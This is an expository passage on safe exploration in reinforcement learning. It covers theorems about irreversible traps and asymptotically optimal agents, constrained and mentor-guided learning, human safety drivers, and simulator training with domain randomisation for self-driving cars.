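The algorithm also needs much knowledge that it doesn't acquire by acting. Its designers must supply $L$ and the noise level, and must be right that the policy works at the origin and that abstaining is safe. Abstaining can be unsafe, for example when a car stops on a railway crossing. At a real cliff, the reward may drop by 100 points within a metre. In that case $L$ would have to be 100 per metre, and the agent could lose about 100 points even a metre from home.

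Liaw and Plaut point out another limit of their model. No loss in it is irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. They suggest that inescapable states would model catastrophe more strictly.

### An agent guaranteed to become optimal everywhere

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies environments that may contain such states. It allows any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The rules may change over time, the agent may not observe everything, and the environment never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards.

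The agent they consider comes with a strong guarantee. Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^{\pi}_\nu$ for the value of the agent's policy in environment $\nu$, and $V^{*}_\nu$ for the best value that any policy could achieve there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^{*}_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows. In other words, it eventually does as well as possible.

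But the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, because both values start from the same history. If the car is at the bottom of a ravine, the best policy from there earns nothing, and so does the car. The gap is zero, so the car counts as optimal. Hutter argued for this kind of comparison in 2000, saying that one shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. That is a fair way to judge a learner, but it doesn't protect the passengers.

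Even this lenient guarantee is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose the ability to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed, or after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, even with a small probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It is normal for a chess program to be unable to destroy itself, but a car in that condition probably can't drive.

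The theorem depends on the paper's No Heaven assumption that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may receive maximal rewards, even infinitely often, but it can't get into a position where nearly all its future rewards are nearly maximal.

Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent never drives through the guard rail. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the agent goes through the rail, and then give the maximum reward forever. A computer program could produce this environment, so the guarantee covers it. Since the agent never goes through the rail, it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, a value of 1 is always within reach through the rail. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value doesn't come close to 1 otherwise, so the gap never closes and the agent isn't asymptotically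 optimal after all. The same contradiction arises if the agent goes through the rail five times and then stops, because another environment could give the maximum reward after the sixth time.

So the agent has to try everything infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that recurs. If some plan has a chance of at least $\epsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance that the agent survives $k$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^k$. For an $\epsilon$ of 1 per cent, that is 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts. It goes to zero as the attempts continue, so the agent escapes destruction only if the opportunities to try the plan run out.

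A similar theorem holds for a weaker guarantee, under which the gap only has to disappear on average over time. Cohen and colleagues also looked at three existing agents, each designed to meet one of these two guarantees. All three explore enough to get destroyed or incapacitated, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. One of them uses Thompson sampling, so it repeatedly picks a possible environment at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as though that environment were the true one. It can therefore act as though a magic guard rail exists even when it assigns that a very low probability.

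### Whether a practical agent needs such a guarantee

The obvious reply is that nobody needs a car that performs well in worlds with magic guard rails. One of the three researchers recalls in the paper that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. By not trying, he gave up asymptotic optimality but avoided the risk of dying from the fall.

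A Bayesian agent can make the same choice. It starts with a prior probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected value. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent chooses between two buttons. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, unless it is a dud that always gives 0. The agent assigns a prior probability of ½ to a dud and ¼ to a button that works from the start, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the unknown button once at the beginning, and keeping to it if it gives a reward, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries the button at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability of a dud rises to about 99 per cent. Another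 try then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent should never press that button again. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which reasons in this way about all computable environments, may also stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues think that is reasonable.

This reply answers the theorem, since an agent that doesn't promise to succeed everywhere doesn't have to try everything. But it doesn't show that an agent can do without outside knowledge, because the Bayesian agent's good choices come from its prior. In the example, a failed try loses half a point, and the prior correctly excludes anything worse. If a failed first try instead meant earning nothing forever, trying the other button would be worth only 0.25, given the same ¼ chance of immediate success. An agent whose prior included this trap would keep to the safe button. An agent with the original prior would expect 0.5875 from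 the other button and press it, with a ¾ chance of earning nothing forever.

People rely on similar knowledge when they explore. A driver who tries an unfamiliar street to see whether it is quicker doesn't know how long it will take, but she is confident that city streets don't end in a sheer drop. Being wrong about the travel time can't do her lasting harm. A learner that has to be equally ignorant about everything can't restrict its exploration to harmless unknowns in this way.

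### How standard theory avoids the problem

Researchers have proved many favourable theorems about learning by trial and error. These are consistent with the danger of exploration because they rest on assumptions under which no single mistake can ruin the agent.

The simplest of these assumptions is a limit on losses. If every action earns at most 1 point less than the best one, an agent with ten actions can try each once and lose at most 10 points, which is negligible over a million rounds. That is enough when an action affects only the present reward. When it also affects the next state, one bad action could lead to a lifetime of bad rewards, so theorists usually add one of two further assumptions. Either somebody returns the agent to the start at the end of each episode, or the agent can get from any state to any other on its own. On the mountain road, either a crane retrieves the car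 after every fall, or the car can climb out of the ravine. Plaut and colleagues consider measuring an agent only from its present position a less obvious form of the same assumption, because an agent that has gone to Hell can then count as successful.

Most simplifying assumptions in a theory do little damage, but Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming a world without traps is different. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers left out the possibility of catastrophic failure.

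*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measures how much depends on the resets. Its tasks run in physics simulators and have a setting, $\rho$, that controls the extent of the inescapable region on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether a situation is inescapable, a program saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back, and then restores the saved state. In one task, a robot arm moves an object across a table, and a higher $\rho$ puts the goal nearer the edge. Among agents trained without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent as $\rho$ increased. Among agents trained with resets, it stayed at zero.

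To test whether the task simply gets harder near the edge, Shaik and Venkataraman built a second version with a shelf just below the table top, within the arm's reach. The object went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended with it out of reach. In a navigation task with a force field too strong to escape, algorithms designed to learn without resets also got stuck more often as the field grew, as did algorithms designed for safety. None of them got stuck in a version whose field was weak enough to escape.

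Resets matter because they stop small risks from accumulating. If an agent has a constant risk of one in 10,000 per step of entering a state it can't escape on its own, then without resets it has less than a one in 20,000 chance of still being free after 100,000 steps. If someone resets it every hundred steps, the risk is about 1 per cent per episode and doesn't carry over to the next. The agent will still get trapped about ten times over 100,000 steps, but someone will free it each time.

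Without resets, an agent has a chance of staying free indefinitely only if its risk of getting caught shrinks fast enough. In the navigation task, a method that plans with a learned world model came closest to this. Its finished policy crossed the force field at high speed and never got caught, although the agent had got caught while exploring.

### Which premise each remedy denies

An agent can learn about the cliff without falling off it only if at least one of the four premises is false. The premises also show where that knowledge has to come from.

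| Premise | What makes it false | Where the knowledge of the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets information only about the actions it takes | Recorded experience; a mentor; people who judge imagined behaviour | Whoever acted in the recordings; the mentor; the judges |
| Dangerous and harmless actions look alike before trial | A safety rule or a safe policy supplied in advance; a known limit on how quickly harm can grow | The designers |
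| The agent has to find out which actions are good | Permission to abstain or to keep to familiar behaviour | Whoever knows that the fallback is safe |
| Mistakes happen in the real world | An engineered simulator; imagined rollouts in a world model | The simulator's authors; the world model's training data |

The table omits resets because they leave all four premises true. The agent still learns about the edge by going over it, and the reset changes only the consequences of the accident.

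Some remedies in the table work only in combination with another. For example, a world model trained only on the agent's own driving also needs recordings made by someone else, or a person who can say that an imagined plunge is bad. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in general, even an agent with a mentor either keeps asking for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less often and stay safe only under a further assumption, such as that the mentor's advice in one situation also holds in similar ones.

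## Learning on the real system with limits, a safe fallback or a human supervisor

Some agents have learned on real machines without an accident, which is the main objection to the claim that an online learner must act unsafely. In 2018, for instance, a small electric car learned to follow a road in about 15 minutes, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. These agents start with something that a pure trial-and-error learner lacks, such as a safe policy, a limit on how quickly danger can grow, or a supervisor. How safe they are depends on what people supply and whether it is correct.

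### A cost signal and a budget

The least that designers can supply is a safety cost $c$ for each step, alongside the reward. With a budget $b$ for the expected total, this turns the MDP into a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le b$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

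The budget limits an average, so a policy can stay within it and still have an occasional accident. Within one drive, low costs at some steps can also offset a high cost at another. Suppose a drive has ten steps and a budget of 1. A cost of 0.1 at every step uses exactly the whole budget, and so does a cost of 0 for nine steps followed by 1 at the tenth, where the car goes over the edge.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore look at each step separately. They set a limit $\tau$ on the cost of any single state and add up only the amounts by which the agent exceeds it. Over $K$ episodes, the total is

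$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\{c(s_h^k)-\tau,\ 0\}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.1, the first drive adds nothing to this total and the second adds 0.9, which no amount of careful driving can cancel.

A stricter measure still doesn't give the agent any earlier warning, because in this model the agent gets a noisy reading of a state's cost only when it arrives there. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts by treating every state as safe. As it finds unsafe states, it works backwards from them to also avoid any state in which every available action might lead to danger. A car doing 80 km/h just before an icy hairpin hasn't crashed yet, but it may have no action left that rules out a crash. The agent also has to learn from experience where each action can lead. It counts a result as possible only after observing it, so it treats braking on ice as safe until it has slid.

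The algorithm's total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $T$ the number of steps. Ignoring constants, with 100 states that is 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 10,000 after a million steps, so the average per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total eventually stops growing with $T$. Some violation still occurs, and Xiong and colleagues say that zero violation is impossible for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the environment.

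The guarantee covers only what the cost signal registers, so a collision sensor would assign no cost to an embarrassing email. The guarantee also assumes that the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. If the algorithm finds no action that can rule out danger in the current state, it ignores the safety costs there and maximizes reward alone. Zero risk can no longer be guaranteed in such a state, but a passenger would still prefer the agent to choose a small risk over a large one.

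### A safe policy with room to spare

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) also states that an agent without any initial information can't ensure zero violation, even with high probability. The paper therefore assumes that the agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least a margin $\kappa$ below the budget. This policy could be an existing rule-based controller or one that imitates an expert. The agent is also given the cost function, which marks being in the ravine as bad, but it has to learn which actions lead there.

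The margin lets the agent try unfamiliar actions without going over budget. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the total cost of a drive can't exceed 1, and the budget is 0.1. The baseline has an expected cost of 0.04, so the margin is 0.06. The agent follows the baseline except at two steps of each drive, where it picks a random action with probability 0.01. However bad those actions are, they add at most 2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02 to the expected cost, which therefore stays at or below 0.06, under the budget of 0.1.

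The agent uses the data to build a model of the environment, along with a bound on how wrong the model's predictions might be for each policy. At first it keeps to the baseline and its random variations. Once the baseline's estimated cost plus its error bound is low enough (for example, below 0.06), the agent may run any policy whose estimated cost plus error bound is at most 0.08, which leaves 0.02 for the random actions. It chooses the one with the largest error bound, because it has the most to learn from that policy. As the model improves, more policies qualify.

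Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while exploring stays within the budget. Once somebody has supplied a safe baseline, the agent needs about as many episodes as comparable agents that explore without any constraint.

But "zero violation" here means that no policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.1, a thousand drives could include about a hundred falls without a violation. The margin between the baseline's expected cost and the budget in effect allows the method to have more accidents than the baseline does. A smaller budget would allow fewer falls but leave less room to explore. A budget of zero would leave no margin, because no baseline could have an expected cost below zero.

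The guarantee also fails if the baseline is worse than the designers think. If its expected cost of 0.04 was estimated from summer driving and its true cost in winter is 0.15, the agent is over budget on its first winter drive. Two related guarantees for constrained problems require much the same assumptions. Plaut and colleagues list these as a strictly safe starting policy, periodic resets and a safety cost that the agent can observe.

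### A limit on how fast danger can grow

An agent can move away from a safe starting point without any accident if it can measure how close it is to danger and knows how quickly danger can increase. Suppose the car wants to find out how fast it can take a certain bend. At each speed $v$ it can measure its safety margin $g(v)$, the share of the tyres' grip it has left, in percentage points. It slides off when the margin falls below zero. A tyre engineer has told the designers that the margin never drops by more than $L$ = 3 points for each extra km/h, so that

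$$g(v') \ge g(v) - L\,|v'-v|$$

At 20 km/h, the car measures a margin of 60 points. Using all of it would take at least 60 / 3 = 20 km/h more, so every speed up to 40 km/h is safe, although the car has never driven at any of them. Suppose the true margin falls by only 1.5 points per km/h and runs out at 60 km/h. If the car always moves to the highest speed it can certify, it goes through these steps:

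| Speed (km/h) | Measured margin (points) | Highest certified speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 15 | 55 |
| 55 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

The steps get shorter as the car approaches the limit, and it never goes past 60. It learns where the danger is without sliding off.

Its safety depends entirely on $L$. If grip drops by 10 points per km/h above 35 km/h, the margin is 37.5 points at 35 km/h and runs out at 38.75 km/h. The measurement at 20 km/h would still certify 40 km/h as safe, but the car would slide off before reaching that speed. No measurement at 20 km/h would reveal the problem. At the edge of a cliff, a correct value of $L$ would be so large that the car could hardly move.

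Cohen and colleagues call these methods bounded exploration. Some allow only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those the agent has already seen, and others allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to its previous state. In both cases, before it acts, the agent needs some basis for judging what will probably happen.

### A prior about what actions do

A prior can provide that basis. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tests how much a prior helps on a slippery bridge in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent has to reach the other side without entering an unsafe square, and 4 per cent of its moves go in a random other direction. It can see which squares within two steps are unsafe, but it has to learn how its moves work.

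The prior takes the form of imaginary past experience. In the accurate prior, each action has gone in the intended direction 96 times and had each of the four other results once, so the agent correctly starts with a 1 per cent estimate for each kind of slip. In the weak prior, the counts are 12 and 1, so the estimate for each slip is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. In the uninformative prior, every count is 1. The agent then adds the results of its real moves to these counts.

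Before each move, the agent estimates the risk of entering an unsafe square within two steps, assuming that it moves as safely as it can after the first. It then adds an allowance for its own uncertainty:

$$\Phi = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}$$

Here $\bar\varrho$ is the estimated risk, $V$ is the variance of that estimate and $C$ is the confidence the designers require. By Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least $C$ confident that the true risk is no higher than $\Phi$, to the extent that its approximations of $\bar\varrho$ and $V$ are good. It chooses among the actions for which $\Phi$ is below a set maximum. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. The required confidence falls as the agent returns to a square, so it can eventually try more actions there.

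Mitta and colleagues averaged the results over ten agents for each setting:

| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Ended in an unsafe square | Crossed the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
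| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |

Some of the improvement over Q-learning comes from the two-step view rather than the prior. Even with an uninformative prior, an agent that could see the unsafe squares entered them in about 11 per cent of episodes at the looser setting, compared with 66 per cent for Q-learning.

Surprisingly, agents with the uninformative prior did much worse with the stricter limit. When such an agent first came within sight of an unsafe square, it didn't know which actions were cautious, so every action seemed too risky and it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then seemed safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent learned to stand still on a square within sight of the danger, and left only when it happened to slip off.

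But the weak prior was safer than the accurate one at the same limit. The accurate prior put the chance of slipping in a given direction at only 1 per cent, so the agent would walk right next to an unsafe square. The weak prior overestimated that risk, which kept the agent one square further away. A prior that overestimates risk can therefore make an agent safer, but it can also make the agent nearly useless. When Mitta and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves, agents with the weak prior and the 1 per cent limit crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, and still entered unsafe squares 14.5 times.

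A moving danger was harder to avoid. In a version of Pac-Man, an agent that estimated its risk three steps ahead was caught by the ghost in 68 of 275 episodes. That was better than Q-learning, which lost all 1,500 of its episodes, but a 25 per cent accident rate would still be unacceptable for a real machine.

### A mentor who answers questions

Unlike a prior, which has to be ready before the agent starts, a mentor can supply knowledge when a situation comes up. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes its chance of catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

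To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

So if the mentor braked at one bend, and the car brakes at a similar bend where the mentor would have done something else, the two actions differ in risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

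This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the car faces a million of them, drawn at random. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided whether braking or steering is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the section's borders and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The risk changes gradually, so local generalisation holds with $L$ = 1, but the car can't learn from the mentor's answer in one section which action is safe in another.

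If the car asks only 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, or about 900,000 rounds, and it guesses wrong in about half of those rounds. Each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the car's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

The proof uses far more sections than the agent asks questions, but far fewer than there are rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the car could ask once in each, while with a million, wrong guesses would be so mild that the car would survive with a probability of about 88 per cent. With a number in between, the chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as the run gets longer, for any agent whose share of rounds with questions shrinks towards zero.

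The example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. (The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated.) For instance, the car might know that the mentor brakes whenever a bend is tighter than some radius, without knowing the radius.

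The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers. In each round, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that policy would take. It then finds the nearest earlier situation in which it observed the mentor taking that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the algorithm queries the mentor. It also queries the mentor at random now and then. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps any mistake from being very harmful.

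For an agent of this kind, the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. How fast they shrink depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds with one dimension, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions they come to 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the guarantee is weak even with a lot of supervision.

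The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it does need a sensible measure of distance between situations. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, two very different cases will be close together on a measure based only on size. On the mountain road, if the measure ignored temperature, the car could apply advice from July in January.

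The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could do by never leaving a safe garage. The 2025 paper extends it to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so if the agent drives into the ravine, its reward is compared with that of a mentor who is still on the road. Under local generalisation and the usual learning assumptions, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help.

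The proof uses three reductions. The first turns a learner that always sees the right answer afterwards into one that sees it only when it asks. The second makes this learner safe by having it ask in unfamiliar situations. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor in an irreversible environment. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient under such conditions. The agent still needs outside knowledge, because it can stop relying on the mentor only after receiving enough answers.

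Neither guarantee implies that the agent will do better than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that can, called Mentee, in response to their own theorem about curiosity and destruction. Mentee never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the actions that are best according to its current probabilities, but the more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is a limit to how much it can learn, and the chance of handing over goes to zero. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

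Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid, where any square might contain a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Over 20 runs, it collected more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

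Even so, Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it chooses its own actions, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. For example, a car whose mentor has taken a hundred bends at 50 km/h might take the next one at that speed too, even if the bend is too sharp.

### A person who takes over

A supervisor can watch all the time and step in when something is about to go wrong, whereas a mentor of this kind waits until the agent asks. Constant supervision therefore also covers cases where the agent is wrongly confident and wouldn't ask. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve used this arrangement in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) for what they describe as the first deep reinforcement learning on a real car. The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera on the roof.

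The task was to follow a private road for 250 metres. The car earned reward for moving forward, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was the distance the car covered without help. The driver took over when the car left its lane and couldn't recover, then put it back in the middle of the road. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. If the driver had to step in for another reason, such as someone else wanting to use the road, an "undo" command removed that episode from training.

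The network started with random weights. One version learned directly from camera images. It trained for 35 episodes, covering 299 metres in 37 minutes, and the driver then had to take over once during the test. Another version first compressed the images with a second network. It trained for 11 episodes, covering 196 metres in 15 minutes, and then drove the whole road without help. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

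This is online learning, and it includes unsafe actions. The second network's first training data came from five episodes of purely random driving, and Kendall and colleagues had to balance how much the random steering taught the car against the safety driver's comfort. The car made mistakes in nearly every training episode, but they did no damage because the safety driver, who already knew about road edges, ended each one early. The car learned which positions made the driver take over without having to learn what would happen if it went past them.

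How well this works elsewhere depends on how much time the supervisor has to react. In the one second a driver takes to react, a car covers about 3 metres at 10 km/h but 22 metres at 80 km/h, which is too far on a road with a drop beside it. Kendall and colleagues tuned the learning settings in a simulator beforehand, so the quarter of an hour doesn't include all the practice behind the result. They also expect the training signal to weaken as the car improves, because takeovers become rare. A car that needs help once in 10,000 kilometres learns very little from each day's driving.

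The supervisor may also block individual actions without ending the episode, as Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2017. Cohen and colleagues consider this a better solution than Mentee if the supervisor can recognise risky actions as they arise, since it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. They doubt that people always can, because a person may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger when an agent begins one.

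Blocking also has to affect what the agent learns. If the supervisor stops the car from steering towards the drop and the car loses no reward, it has no incentive to stop steering that way, and the supervisor can never leave. Each takeover of the Wayve car ended the episode, so the car lost the reward it could have earned on the rest of the road.

Supervision also takes a lot of a person's time. Eleven episodes took a quarter of an hour, but an agent that needs 10 million steps at ten decisions a second would need a supervisor's full attention for about 280 hours, or 35 eight-hour working days, and attention lapses over such long periods. If the car approached the edge 10,000 times, the number of falls in LeCun's example, a supervisor who missed one dangerous moment in a thousand would let it fall ten times.

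## Practising in a simulator built by engineers

Ten thousand falls are too many for a person to supervise, but a simulator can run them for almost no money. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator at Apple that costs under $5 per million kilometres to run. If each of LeCun's 10,000 falls came at the end of a 10-kilometre drive, together they would cost about 50 cents. The car can use the same learning algorithm as it would on a real road, because its mistakes in the simulator do no harm. But it can learn only about the dangers that the engineers programmed into the simulator.

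### From a map to a real car

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a University of Tartu project that aims to put a simulator-trained policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The team began by building the simulated world from a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Vehicles are rectangles, lanes and road edges are line segments, and each car receives the positions and speeds of the objects nearest to it instead of camera images. Ten times a second, the policy sets each car's steering angle and acceleration, and the simulator calculates the car's position a tenth of a second later.

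Each training episode places 32 vehicles in a random 200-metre square of the city for 20 to 40 seconds. A vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses points for colliding, touching the edge of the road or crossing a red light. A standard online algorithm adjusts the policy as the driving data comes in. One of the team's two networks collected 630 years of driving experience in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

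The team doesn't know exactly how a real car will respond to each command, so the program also randomises grip, steering and acceleration from one vehicle to the next. The team then tests the policy, preferably in simulators that other people wrote, because it may have learned the quirks of the program it trained in. Sisask and colleagues tested theirs in two, CARLA and Waymax, and concluded that their cars still collided and left the road too often for real traffic.

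They have therefore not yet moved to a real car. The risk returns when a team does, so the first drives call for low speeds and a safety driver, and the team needs to keep monitoring the car from then on. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) ends its general recipe with testing the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator to match the results, and training again. For example, if the car runs 30 cm wide of its predicted line on wet mornings, the engineers can lower the simulated grip and retrain the policy before the car runs 3 metres wide.

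### Too much grip

In the Tartu team's early experiments, simulated cars took sharp bends faster than any real car could. The simulator did not yet limit the tyres' grip, so fast cornering was a good way to earn reward.

On a flat road, the highest speed at which a car can follow a bend of radius $r$ is

$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Suppose the bend has a radius of 50 metres and the simulator's $\mu$ is always 1, a reasonable value for dry asphalt. The car can then take the bend at 80 km/h, and a policy that earns more for arriving sooner will learn to do so. On a real wet road with a $\mu$ of 0.5, the limit is 56 km/h. At 80 km/h, the tightest curve the tyres can hold there has a radius of 100 metres. After 20 metres, or less than a second, the car is already about 2 metres outside its intended path. Nothing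 in its training was a warning, because it had taken this bend at this speed thousands of times without trouble.

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people tend to run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference it makes to the score of a particular policy $\pi$:

$$G = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

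A car that takes the bend at 40 km/h needs a $\mu$ of only 0.25, so the simulator's error about wet roads doesn't affect it there. A simulator can therefore be useful without being exact. (A small performance gap isn't enough by itself, since a car that goes over the edge in both worlds has one too.)

Simulator errors matter more when a policy is trained to maximise reward. A cautious engineer working with the wrong value of $\mu$ might still have chosen 50 km/h, but such a policy drives at the highest speed that the wrong value makes appear safe. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that transferring these policies to a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

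A simulator can be wrong about more than grip. In most simulators, motors respond instantly, but at 80 km/h a delay of a tenth of a second means that a car travels 2.2 metres before the brakes begin to act. Simulated sensors tend to have simpler noise than real ones, and simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns. Engineers can reduce such errors by measuring the real machine and copying the values into the program, or by training a second model to correct the simulator's predictions where they differ from recorded data. Both methods need some data from the real road.

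### Varying what the engineers don't know

If engineers can't measure how much grip the car will have, they can train it on many different values, which is called domain randomisation. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides this into visual randomisation, which varies features such as lighting and textures, and dynamics randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction.

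Sisask and colleagues draw $\mu$ for each vehicle at random between 0.7 and 1.3 and don't give the policy the value. If the penalty for leaving the road is large enough, the best speed for the 50-metre bend is 67 km/h, which is safe even when $\mu$ is 0.7. They also multiply every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this factor steered too much or too little in CARLA, where vehicles respond to commands in a more complicated way, and so made no meaningful progress. CARLA is also a simulator, so the result is evidence of transfer between two simulators rather than to a real road.

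The protection covers only the range the engineers chose. On the wet road with a $\mu$ of 0.5, 67 km/h is still too fast. Extending the range down to 0.1, for ice, lowers the safe speed to 25 km/h, and a car that can't tell ice from dry asphalt would have to drive that slowly on both. It could go faster on dry asphalt if it learned to estimate the grip from how it responds. Too much variation can also make a task hard to learn. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) describes experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a robot controller transfer to reality, while excessive variation hindered it.

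A wider range doesn't help if the equation itself is wrong. In deep water, a tyre can grip adequately at 70 km/h but ride up on a film of water at 90 and lose nearly all its grip. If the program keeps $\mu$ constant during a drive, the car will never meet a road that becomes slippery as it speeds up, however many values it trains on. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that randomisation varies the parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may not match reality. The survey also cites a proof that transfer can succeed without any real-world samples, but only if the range of simulated environments covers the real one well enough.

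### Cars that practise on each other

Other drivers are harder to simulate than tyres. One solution is self-play, in which copies of the learner make up the traffic. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents another such simulator, calls this an automatic curriculum because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

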